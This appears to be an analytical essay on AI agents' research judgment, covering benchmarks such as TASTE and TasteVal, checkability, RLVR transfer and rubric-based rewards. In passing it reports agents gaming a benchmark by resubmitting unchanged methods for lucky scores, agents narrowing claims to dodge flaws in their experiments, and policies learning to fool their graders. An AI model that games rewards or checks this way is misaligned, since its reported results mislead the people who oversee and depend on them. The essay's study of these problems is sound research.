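In the later project, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, which is some evidence against the view that agents mainly lack human taste. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. These results seem to conflict with the earlier project, where assigned directions helped a lot. The later agents used a newer model and began with a literature survey, which may have supplied much of what a human adviser would have told them. Neither project tested whether agents could have chosen the problem themselves.

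Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts.

They also tried a case closer to commercial practice, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, against 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full safety training. But Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that same audit. Anthropic's full training also has to deal with problems that nobody has written a test for yet, and Chen and colleagues expect agents to have no measure to optimize for on those problems.

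### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tried to measure a small part of research judgment directly. From sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, it picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose the next step. Another Claude, which was also shown how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

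Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, the sampling error on each figure is about 8 percentage points either way, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human researcher had chosen badly, and says that this rules out a like-for-like comparison. A 64% win rate in these contests therefore doesn't show that the model is a better researcher than the human. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

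The two results can be combined to see how much the selection matters. If a share *d* of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves, the model has the better suggestion in this share of all cases:

$$0.64\,d + 0.20\,(1-d)$$

This exceeds one half only when *d* is above 0.68, which means the model would have to be working with someone who goes astray in more than two thirds of their decisions. The estimate is rough, because the 20% covers several models and many real decisions are neither detours nor strong moves. But it is a better guide to the current situation than the 64% alone.

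Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge was biased, and it shows that the judge doesn't favor Claude's suggestions regardless of what the human did. It can't remove the effect of hindsight, though. The judge knows how the human's choice turned out, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion. The judge is therefore comparing an untested plan with a known disappointment on detours and with a known success on strong moves, which probably raises the first figure and lowers the second.

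The increase from 51% to 64% is less vulnerable to this, since both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests models are getting better at noticing when an investigation has gone wrong, or is about to. Anthropic calls it an early signal, which seems fair. But the test covers only judgments that get quick feedback, not the choice of what to investigate.

### Judging research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, tested a skill closer to choosing a research problem. In their benchmark, a model sees two proposals for AI safety experiments and has to pick the one an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60% right, and they estimate that experts would get 77%. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and the lowest scored about 41%.

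How to interpret these numbers depends on where the "right" answers came from. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals by human researchers and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have motivated them. After some filtering and additions, this gave 45 questions. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in total. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

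Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preferences against those of the two people in the other pair, who hadn't been part of the discussion. For proposals that answered the same question, agreement came out as follows:

| Judgments included | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
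| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

When experienced researchers judged which of two of these proposals was better, their agreement with one another was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, only among the judgments that researchers held with strong confidence, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. The 83% figure comes from only 18 pairs of proposals, but a similar filter raised agreement from 64% to 79% on a much larger set of proposals written for different questions.

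Recordings of the discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A careful reader could fix those mistakes. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about how the world works, such as whether a technique would generalize, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Experiments could eventually settle many of the disputes about expectations, but not disputes about how much novelty is worth.

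The final benchmark contains 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues also limited how many pairs each proposal could appear in, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs.

The 77% is an estimate of how often other researchers' scores agree with these labels. Nobody sat down and took the test. It is therefore a measure of agreement on the easiest cases, and a model could score well below 100% without making any real mistakes. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer and that researchers make errors independently, each being right with probability *a*. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

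$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.77$$

This gives *a* ≈ 0.87. A perfect judge of proposals would match the labels only 87% of the time, because the other 13% of labels would be wrong. Real researchers have similar training and follow the same fashions, so their errors aren't independent, and the true ceiling could be higher or lower. Fable 5's 60% is still well below that ceiling.

I would be equally cautious about Fable 5's lead over the other models.

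If all 19 models tested had guessed, there would be a fair chance of at least one scoring just outside the range expected from chance. Fable 5's improvement from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason is better evidence that it has some real ability. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing proposals in pairs and when scoring them one at a time.

Some of the models' errors look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. They also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A model that makes this mistake may have better judgment than its score suggests, but the mistake would still affect a research team using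 the model.

TASTE covers one field, one model's proposals and ten researchers' opinions. It can't show whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research. Baig and colleagues mention other attempts to measure taste that use citations or experimental results instead of a few experts' opinions, but those standards have their own flaws.

### Whole research projects

Most tests isolate one part of research, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on the whole process. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had to answer the questions and write their own papers, which the original researchers then graded.

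One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model for tables has changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, paid computing time for experiments and full internet access.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable draft, but did none of the research engineering. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

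The original researchers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own early ideas, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them when the results were weak. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "proof by example".

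Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly found serious flaws, many of which the human reviewers later raised too. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments, as the flaws required. The AI reviews also listed fatal problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents treated both as about equally important.

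Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility that models can already judge research better than they can do it. They point out, however, that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as good a judge.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. A second run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, reproduced nearly all the same failures, so they probably weren't specific to one model. Kirgis and colleagues chose expert graders because ordinary peer review is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

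Companies' internal figures look better, partly because "open-ended" can mean different things. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, as judged by another Claude, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one session, Claude had to find out why a software upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Nobody told Claude how to find the cause, but anyone could see whether the jobs stopped crashing, whereas the agents that failed to write a good paper had no such signal of success.

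OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) makes the stronger-sounding claim that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

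The intern needs a fair amount of supervision. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are shorter than the several-day jobs in OpenAI's definition. An automated classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. Leaving them out seems reasonable for measuring coding, but it could exclude a lot of research, where uncertain outcomes are common.

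OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. This fits its statement that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. But share of text is a poor measure of who does the thinking, because "Drop this project" is three words and the code for the project might be thousands of lines.

### How much lagging judgment limits overall progress

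None of this shows how much faster AI research as a whole is moving. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of the company's February 2026 risk report, cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also criticized the risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

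Anthropic thinks Claude's weak judgment might not slow research much, because it believes progress comes mostly from scaling up and fixing what breaks. Ideas as big as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and Claude is already good at the incremental work in between. If choosing directions is only a few percent of the work, people can hand the rest to Claude and each direct many more projects. Anthropic thinks this implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never develops good judgment.

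The first part of the argument is persuasive, and the fixed-score results support it. The claim of "compounding" needs more support. If people keep 5% of the work and AI does the other 95% instantly, the bottleneck formula gives a speedup of at most 20 times. That would be extraordinary, but better coding models wouldn't raise the limit. Anthropic also reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. That makes choosing well more valuable, so people's share of the work may grow.

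The opposing view is that judgment is already the main constraint. Iyer argues this in *Does AI speed up research?* from experience as a research assistant, which is thin evidence about AI laboratories. The essay also describes a useful model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, which compares improving an algorithm to picking apples. A robot quickly picks the low apples, but sending it up the same tree again doesn't get the high ones. As Iyer reports it, agents in March 2026 could find improvements worth about a week of professional work, but running an agent twice didn't yield two weeks' worth. A taller robot could reach the high apples without any judgment, so the model doesn't establish that judgment is what agents lack. It does explain how agents can make huge gains on a fixed task while overall progress speeds up only modestly.

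Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any increase in human labor or computing power. They track algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. They write *C* for the model's capabilities and *Ȧ* for the pace at which efficiency improves. An elasticity, *ε*, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In their baseline model, progress accelerates on its own if

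$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term describes how past progress affects the next improvement. It tends to be below 1 because researchers find the easy ideas first. The second term is the feedback loop in which more efficient training produces more capable models, which then help find further improvements. Suppose the first term is 0.5 and each elasticity in the loop is 0.6. The total is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.86, so without more people or computers, growth gradually slows. If the contribution of capabilities to new improvements rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the total becomes 1.04 and growth speeds up.

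Poor judgment would weaken that link. Cunningham and colleagues give "lack of taste" as one reason human labor could remain a bottleneck: if agents can help with only some parts of research, making them better at those parts yields less and less. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could also weaken the link, even if the agents had excellent taste.

Their rough calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Based on the speedups that AI engineers report, the increase per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research productivity would grow by a factor of about 2.4 at 9% per point and about 4 at 15%.

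So Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't currently in a self-sustaining acceleration. AI could still be making research much faster, because the threshold concerns whether the speedup can sustain itself. They also see ample evidence that the return has been rising lately, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. The 9% figure relies on self-reported productivity, so if engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, the true figure is lower. The calculation also doesn't separate judgment from the other bottlenecks, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the shortfall better judgment would remove.

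## Whether checkability explains the difference

Models are better at coding than at judgment, but this alone doesn't show that automatic checks are the reason, because the two differ in many other ways. A better test is to compare the parts of a single task that a program scores with the parts that it doesn't.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

Open-source software allows this comparison. A contributor submits a change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the shared code. Tests check what the code does, but maintainers also care about documentation and whether the next person can understand the code.

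In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real issues from two large projects. It passed the maintainers' hidden tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then read 15 submissions, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix one that had passed. The maintainers had needed an average of 1.3 hours to do the whole job.

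METR mentions RLVR as a reason to expect such a gap, but the drop from 38% to zero makes the gap look bigger than it is. A mergeable submission had to get five things right, and the tests mainly covered one of them. Suppose an agent is equally good at all five and gets each right 38% of the time, independently. It will get all five right in 0.38⁵ ≈ 0.8% of attempts, so a reviewer who reads 15 submissions will probably find none to merge.

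Comparing the five qualities one at a time is fairer. METR's percentages imply that 12 of the 15 submissions had missing or incorrect core functionality, 11 had formatting or typing errors, and nine had other problems with code quality. Only the agent's own tests were clearly worse than its core functionality, with 14 of 15 inadequate. In this small sample, the agent wasn't generally better at core functionality, which the hidden tests scored, than at the other qualities.

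The formatting errors are also hard to explain with the simple version of the theory. Programs that check formatting have existed for decades, so the agent can't have failed because formatting was uncheckable. Perhaps nobody had rewarded it for formatting, or its instructions didn't stress formatting enough. A possible check affects training only if a developer uses it.

In a larger follow-up by METR (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. The adjusted merge rates still averaged about 24 percentage points below the models' pass rates on the tests.

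That is strong evidence of a gap, but some of the gap comes from bad tests. Maintainers rejected some submissions because the code didn't fix the bug or broke something else, failures that better tests could have caught. Errors in the other direction, like the overly strict tests that OpenAI found in this benchmark, would make the true gap smaller. METR assumed that maintainers would reject everything the tests rejected. In a small check of 27 issues, it found only one with a valid patch that the tests had rejected, and correcting for this hardly changed the results.

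The causal claim is about progress, so the trends in merge rates and test scores matter more than the gap between them. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the tests don't score. The newest model in the comparison dates from autumn 2025.

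*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of the reward more directly by changing it. The study kept the usual reward for correct answers and added a second one from a discriminator, a model that learns to tell the policy's outputs from human examples. On bug fixing, the new policy did as well as one trained with RLVR alone and made significantly smaller edits. So rewarding a quality that RLVR neglects can improve it without any loss of correctness. The experiment doesn't establish how much RLVR contributed to the oversized edits, since a model may write bloated fixes before any RL.

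### Data, investment, context and noise

One rival explanation is that pretraining data covers coding better than it covers research decisions. It contains a lot of finished code, often next to the bug report that prompted it, but researchers seldom publish the reasons for their decisions. A paper describes the experiment its authors ran and usually leaves out the ones they considered and rejected.

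*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) gives some support to the explanation based on pretraining data. It applied RL to Qwen models in six domains: math, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Math, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, readily improved even when the RL used tasks from other domains. All six domains had usable rewards, so checkability alone can't explain why some improved more easily. But pretraining data and checks work together, because pretraining largely determines how many early successes RLVR can reinforce.

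Investment is harder to separate from checkability. The same paper observes that the vast majority of work on RL for reasoning trains and tests models only on math and code. According to *Golden Goose* (2026), developers typically discard tasks with long or open-ended solutions because an automatic check is hard to build. If checks attract investment and investment produces progress, then investment is part of the checkability explanation rather than an alternative to it. But companies also have other reasons to invest in coding, such as customers who will pay for it and engineers who want it for themselves. Separating the effects of checkability and investment would require a skill that is easy to check but that few developers have trained. Formatting in 2025 may have been a small example.

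Models may also lack context. A researcher remembers what the team tried last year and which dataset nobody trusts, while a model often gets only a short prompt. METR read all 18 issues in its first study and judged that none required private knowledge, partly because both projects hold their discussions in public. Missing context is therefore a poor explanation for the failures in that study, but a much better one for failures in research decisions, which often depend on things nobody wrote down.

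The last rival is that judgment is improving but noisy labels hide it. Suppose a model picks the truly better of two proposals with probability *q*, and each label is right with probability *a*. If the errors are independent, the model's measured accuracy is

$$qa + (1-q)(1-a) = (1-a) + (2a-1)\,q$$

With *a* = 0.87, the rough estimate for TASTE, a real gain of 10 points raises the score by only 7.4. TASTE has 92 pairs, so the sampling error on each score is about 5 points, and the gain could easily go undetected. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) counts an answer only if the model chooses correctly with the options in both orders, so its top score of 59.7% isn't directly comparable to the similar top score on TASTE. Noise can't explain everything, though, because the original researchers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues gave detailed reasons for rejecting the agents' papers.

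Models' research judgment looks much better when it is measured by results rather than by opinions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight machine learning problems, including choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning existing models. The model being tested chose and interpreted the experiments, while a separate agent, kept the same across runs, wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

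The main measure was how much less compute a model needed than the expert to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this figure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Both trends can be real because scores tend to rise slowly late in a run. If an expert spends the last 20 of 40 hours on a tiny improvement, a slightly better researcher might reach the same score at hour 20 and so count as twice as efficient.

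*TasteVal* rules out two of the rival explanations, since the experts and models had the same information and the score didn't depend on anyone's taste. It can't be used to distinguish noise from checkability, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, and both explanations predict visible progress on such tasks. They also supplied the research problems, so the models never had to choose one.

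### The cost of an informative reward

A pretraining experiment has an objective result, such as one training recipe giving a lower error than another, so by the simplest definition it is as checkable as a unit test. But a unit test takes seconds, while the experiment may occupy many processors for days, and its result may be weak evidence that one recipe is better if chance could have produced the difference.

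It is therefore more useful to ask what one informative reward costs. A rough version is

$$\text{cost per informative reward} = \frac{g + nv}{u}$$

where *g* is the cost of producing an attempt, *v* is the cost of checking it once, *n* is the number of checks needed to see past the noise, and *u* is the share of attempts whose rewards teach the policy anything. In GRPO, *u* falls when whole groups pass or fail together.

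Suppose a coding attempt takes 0.01 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor), its tests take almost no compute, and half the groups have mixed results. An informative reward then takes 0.02 GPU-hours. Now suppose a research proposal takes 0.1 GPU-hours to write and needs eight test runs of 40 GPU-hours each. Experimental scores rarely tie, so *u* is taken to be 1. An informative reward then takes about 320 GPU-hours, or 16,000 times as much. The developer could run each experiment once and let training average out the noise over more proposals, but would still need compute for the extra runs.

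To detect a difference half as large with the same confidence, a team needs about four times as many runs. As training recipes mature, most of the remaining improvements are small, so each informative reward may require more runs.

RL also uses many rewards. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models for 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 answers per problem, or about 1.6 million graded answers for a modest academic experiment. If each answer were instead a full attempt at a *TasteVal* problem, which can take up to 40 GPU-hours, the run could take 65 million GPU-hours, enough to occupy 10,000 GPUs for about nine months. A sensible developer would use far fewer attempts, but the model would then have to learn much more from each one.

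How hard an answer is to check also depends on what the grader already knows. *Rethinking Verifiability*, a blog essay, points out that a competition math answer is easy to check only with the answer key. Without it, checking is almost as hard as solving the problem. Someone had to produce each key once, and it can then be used to grade any number of attempts, but a new research question has no key.

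On this view, checkability is a matter of degree, and the boundary can move. Cheaper computing would move it, and so would smaller experiments if they answered the same question as the large ones, which they may not. In the work by Wen and colleagues, one of the methods that agents developed on small models made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4. A reward based on small experiments can be accurate about small models and still not inform the decision that a company cares about.

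There is still only indirect evidence that the difference is caused by how long feedback takes. Agents do well where experiments take minutes or hours, but those problems also tend to be better defined. Separating the two effects would require giving one group of policies fast feedback and another group slow feedback on the same problem.

### Transfer to tasks that training didn't check

If skills transferred freely between subjects, checkability would matter much less, because a developer could train on math and code and get research judgment as a by-product. In controlled studies of transfer, researchers usually train one copy of a model with RL on math answers and another with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates worked examples. They then test both on other subjects.

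Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 public models and found that most of those that did well in math hadn't carried the gains over to other fields. In their own experiment on a Qwen model, gains from reinforcement learning (RL) did transfer, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often hurt performance in other fields. The model scored 69.2 on a test of following instructions before this training, 70.0 after RL, and 42.3 after SFT on a teacher model's reasoning.

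Cheng and colleagues used the same Qwen base model with math data from that project, and added a Gemma model from Google. Their results were much less tidy. The table gives scores before and after math-only RL:

| Test | Qwen (2025 study) | Qwen (2026 study) | Gemma (2026 study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
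| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Recognizing made-up claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

Math training helped with programming and science in both Qwen experiments, but the results differed on following instructions and made-up claims. The large gains on conversational questions may be partly superficial, because a base model that scores 10% could be failing to give answers in the expected form. In the later study, SFT did worse than RL on most of the nonmathematical tests, but it raised Qwen's science score to 56.1, compared with 47.3 for RL.

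Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by separating a model's choice of strategy from how well it carries the strategy out. On their account, RL makes the strategies that worked in training more likely, even on other tasks, so performance improves on tasks that need those strategies and falls on tasks that need ones RL made less likely. They found that the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question after RL, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers after RL used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the question.

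The effect of RLVR on research judgment would then depend on which habits it strengthens. *Rethinking Verifiability* suggests that training encourages a policy to represent whether its own work is correct, because it earns more reward if it recognizes a mistake and backtracks. This habit might help a model notice that an investigation has stalled, but it is less obvious how it would help the model choose what to investigate.

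All the tests in the table are also checkable, so they measure transfer to tasks that these training runs didn't check, which is easier to find than transfer to tasks that nobody can check. Studies of open-ended work are less encouraging. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) found that public models trained on math reasoning did poorly at chat and creative writing. The paper's own models, which also reasoned before answering but got rewards from a model of human preferences, scored 10 to 25 points higher on average. The math models had different training histories, and some had learned by imitation, so RLVR isn't solely responsible for the difference. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that process images, where SFT tended to do better on open-ended tests and RL was slightly ahead on multiple-choice and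 true-or-false ones.

In Bhaskar and colleagues' more controlled comparison, all the models were trained with the same kind of preference reward, and those that reasoned first beat those that didn't by 3 to 8 points on average on two chat benchmarks. Long reasoning can therefore help with open-ended work, but a model seems to need some reward for such work to learn how to use it there.

If a company's next model had much better research judgment, and the company had disclosed no training aimed at it, this would count against the forecast that judgment must stay weak until someone builds a grader for it. But it wouldn't show that skill at coding had carried over. A new model usually differs from the last in its pretraining data, size and human feedback as well as its RL, and the company may have trained it on research decisions without saying so. A convincing test would start with copies of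 one base model, give only some of them RL on code, and compare the results of the experiments they chose. Even if the RL-trained copies chose better, judgment could still be improving more slowly than coding.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

The hope of training on harder tasks depends partly on people or models being able to recognize good work they couldn't have produced. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* disagrees at a basic level with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who it says believes that checking solutions is generally easy. If that belief is correct, people can safely delegate a great deal of work because they will notice when it is bad.

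The first objection to the checkability explanation is a selection effect. In computer science, the standard examples of easy checking come from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is unsurprising that checking is easier than solving there. Elsewhere, checking can be harder. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop.

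The optimists reply that a checker needn't handle every possible program. It can reject one that is too convoluted to understand and require a simpler version or a proof. In RL terms, this grader accepts false negatives in order to avoid false positives. The experiments by Egashira and colleagues, where false positives did the lasting damage, suggest that this is a good tradeoff. But in research, a grader that rejects whatever it can't evaluate will favor proposals with quick, obvious payoffs, which some of the best ideas lack.

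Software's security is harder to check than its basic functions. Wei notes that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while anyone can quickly check whether it works. That is true of loading the page and posting a photo. But to establish that the site is secure, a checker has to rule out every security hole, while an attacker needs to find only one. The optimists answer that a specific hole is easy to confirm once someone points it out, so AI critics could find flaws for people to verify. This should help a lot, but confirming the flaws that critics find doesn't establish that there are no others.

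Training makes that last problem worse, because RL optimizes the policy against the grader. Suppose only one in 100,000 of a policy's outputs would fool the grader. A person who reads a few dozen reports a year would probably never see one. Over the 1.6 million graded answers in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a policy would produce about 16 of them even if training never made them more common, and each would earn an undeserved reward. If the policy learns to repeat whatever those outputs have in common, they soon stop being rare. The grader therefore must not be fooled by any output the policy can find.

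## Rubrics and language models as graders

A research proposal has no answer key, but a second language model can read it and give it a score. GRPO can use that score as a reward, just as it uses a test result. The grader accepts any text, so it is far more general than a test suite, but it makes mistakes that a policy can learn to trigger.

### From one mark to a checklist

The simplest grader reads a question and an answer and gives a mark from 1 to 10. The mark comes with no account of what the grader valued, and graders that learn from people's preferences tend to favor superficial features such as length and formatting. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a rubric instead, which is a list of explicit criteria for one particular question. One round of their method goes like this:

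1. A strong model (OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o) reads the question and a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or pitfall, meaning a common mistake to avoid.
2. The policy, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, answers the question 16 times.
3. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether each answer meets each criterion, yes or no.
4. A weighted average turns these verdicts into one reward between 0 and 1.
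5. GRPO updates the policy.

The weighted average is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Gunjal and colleagues set the weight *w* by hand, at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In another version, the grader sees the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose weights. This version did best overall.

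Compared with rewards based on a plain mark from 1 to 10, rubric-based rewards raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria from physicians. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the gain was 7%. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test for HealthBench, so the policy may partly have learned to give answers that this grader scores highly. The GPQA result doesn't have this problem.

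In a separate experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, training on marks given without a rubric or reference answer led to a score of 23.9%. Showing the grader a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer gave 32.0%, and rubrics based on a reference answer gave 35.9%. A new research question has no reference answer, so 32.0% is the more relevant figure for research.

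Careful weighting of the criteria seems to matter less than their content. Removing the labels from the criteria changed the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Using the same generic criteria for every question did worse than using specific ones.

A rubric also inherits the mistakes in its source. One of the published science examples is a question about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", and its rubric gives credit for explaining how they work. A policy that pointed out the error could lose marks for doing so.

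### A perfect score for a pointless experiment

Suppose a team has built a filter for its training text. One part removes exact copies, another removes near copies, and a third removes website menus. The policy has to propose an ablation study, an experiment that switches off one part of a system at a time to see how much each contributes. The rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
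|---|---|---|
| Switches off one part at a time and changes nothing else | Essential | 1.0 |
| Trains each version at least three times and reports the spread | Important | 0.7 |
| Fits the computing budget | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids tuning anything on the test data | Pitfall | 0.9 |

A proposal that meets all four criteria gets 2.9/2.9 = 1. Without the repeated runs, it gets 2.2/2.9 ≈ 0.76. A proposal that changes several parts at once isn't an ablation study, but it still gets 1.9/2.9 ≈ 0.66 because a fatal flaw only loses it some of the points in a weighted average.

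Suppose the team already knows that the whole filter is worth about half a point on its benchmark, and that the standard deviation between repeated runs is also half a point. Each part then contributes about a sixth of a point on average. With three runs per version, the standard error of a comparison is about 0.41 points, more than twice the effect. The proposal got a perfect score, but it has too few runs to measure an effect of this size. The team would need about 72 runs of each version to make the standard error half the size of the effect.

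A better rubric could require enough runs, since a program can calculate how many are needed. But the 72-run version of the experiment might be pointless too. If all three parts take almost no compute to run, the team may keep them all whatever the result. The rubric's author could add the criterion "the result would change what the team does next". The grader would then need information about the team's plans, and a policy could often satisfy the criterion by adding a sentence that says the result matters.

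*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, describes good criteria as explicit, independent and separately verifiable. Such criteria work well for the components of a sound experiment, but whether the experiment is worth running depends on how the components fit together and on what the team already knows.

### Training a model to write research plans

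In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) applied this method to research. They trained a policy to write a plan of at most 750 words for a given research goal. They extracted the rubrics from published papers because getting them from experts would have been expensive.

For each paper, Llama 4 Maverick wrote up to three training examples, each with a goal describing the researchers' problem, 15 criteria, and a short reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 then cut each example's criteria to 10 and kept the best example for each paper. The machine learning set had 6,872 goals from papers accepted at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. Goel and colleagues built similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative fields.

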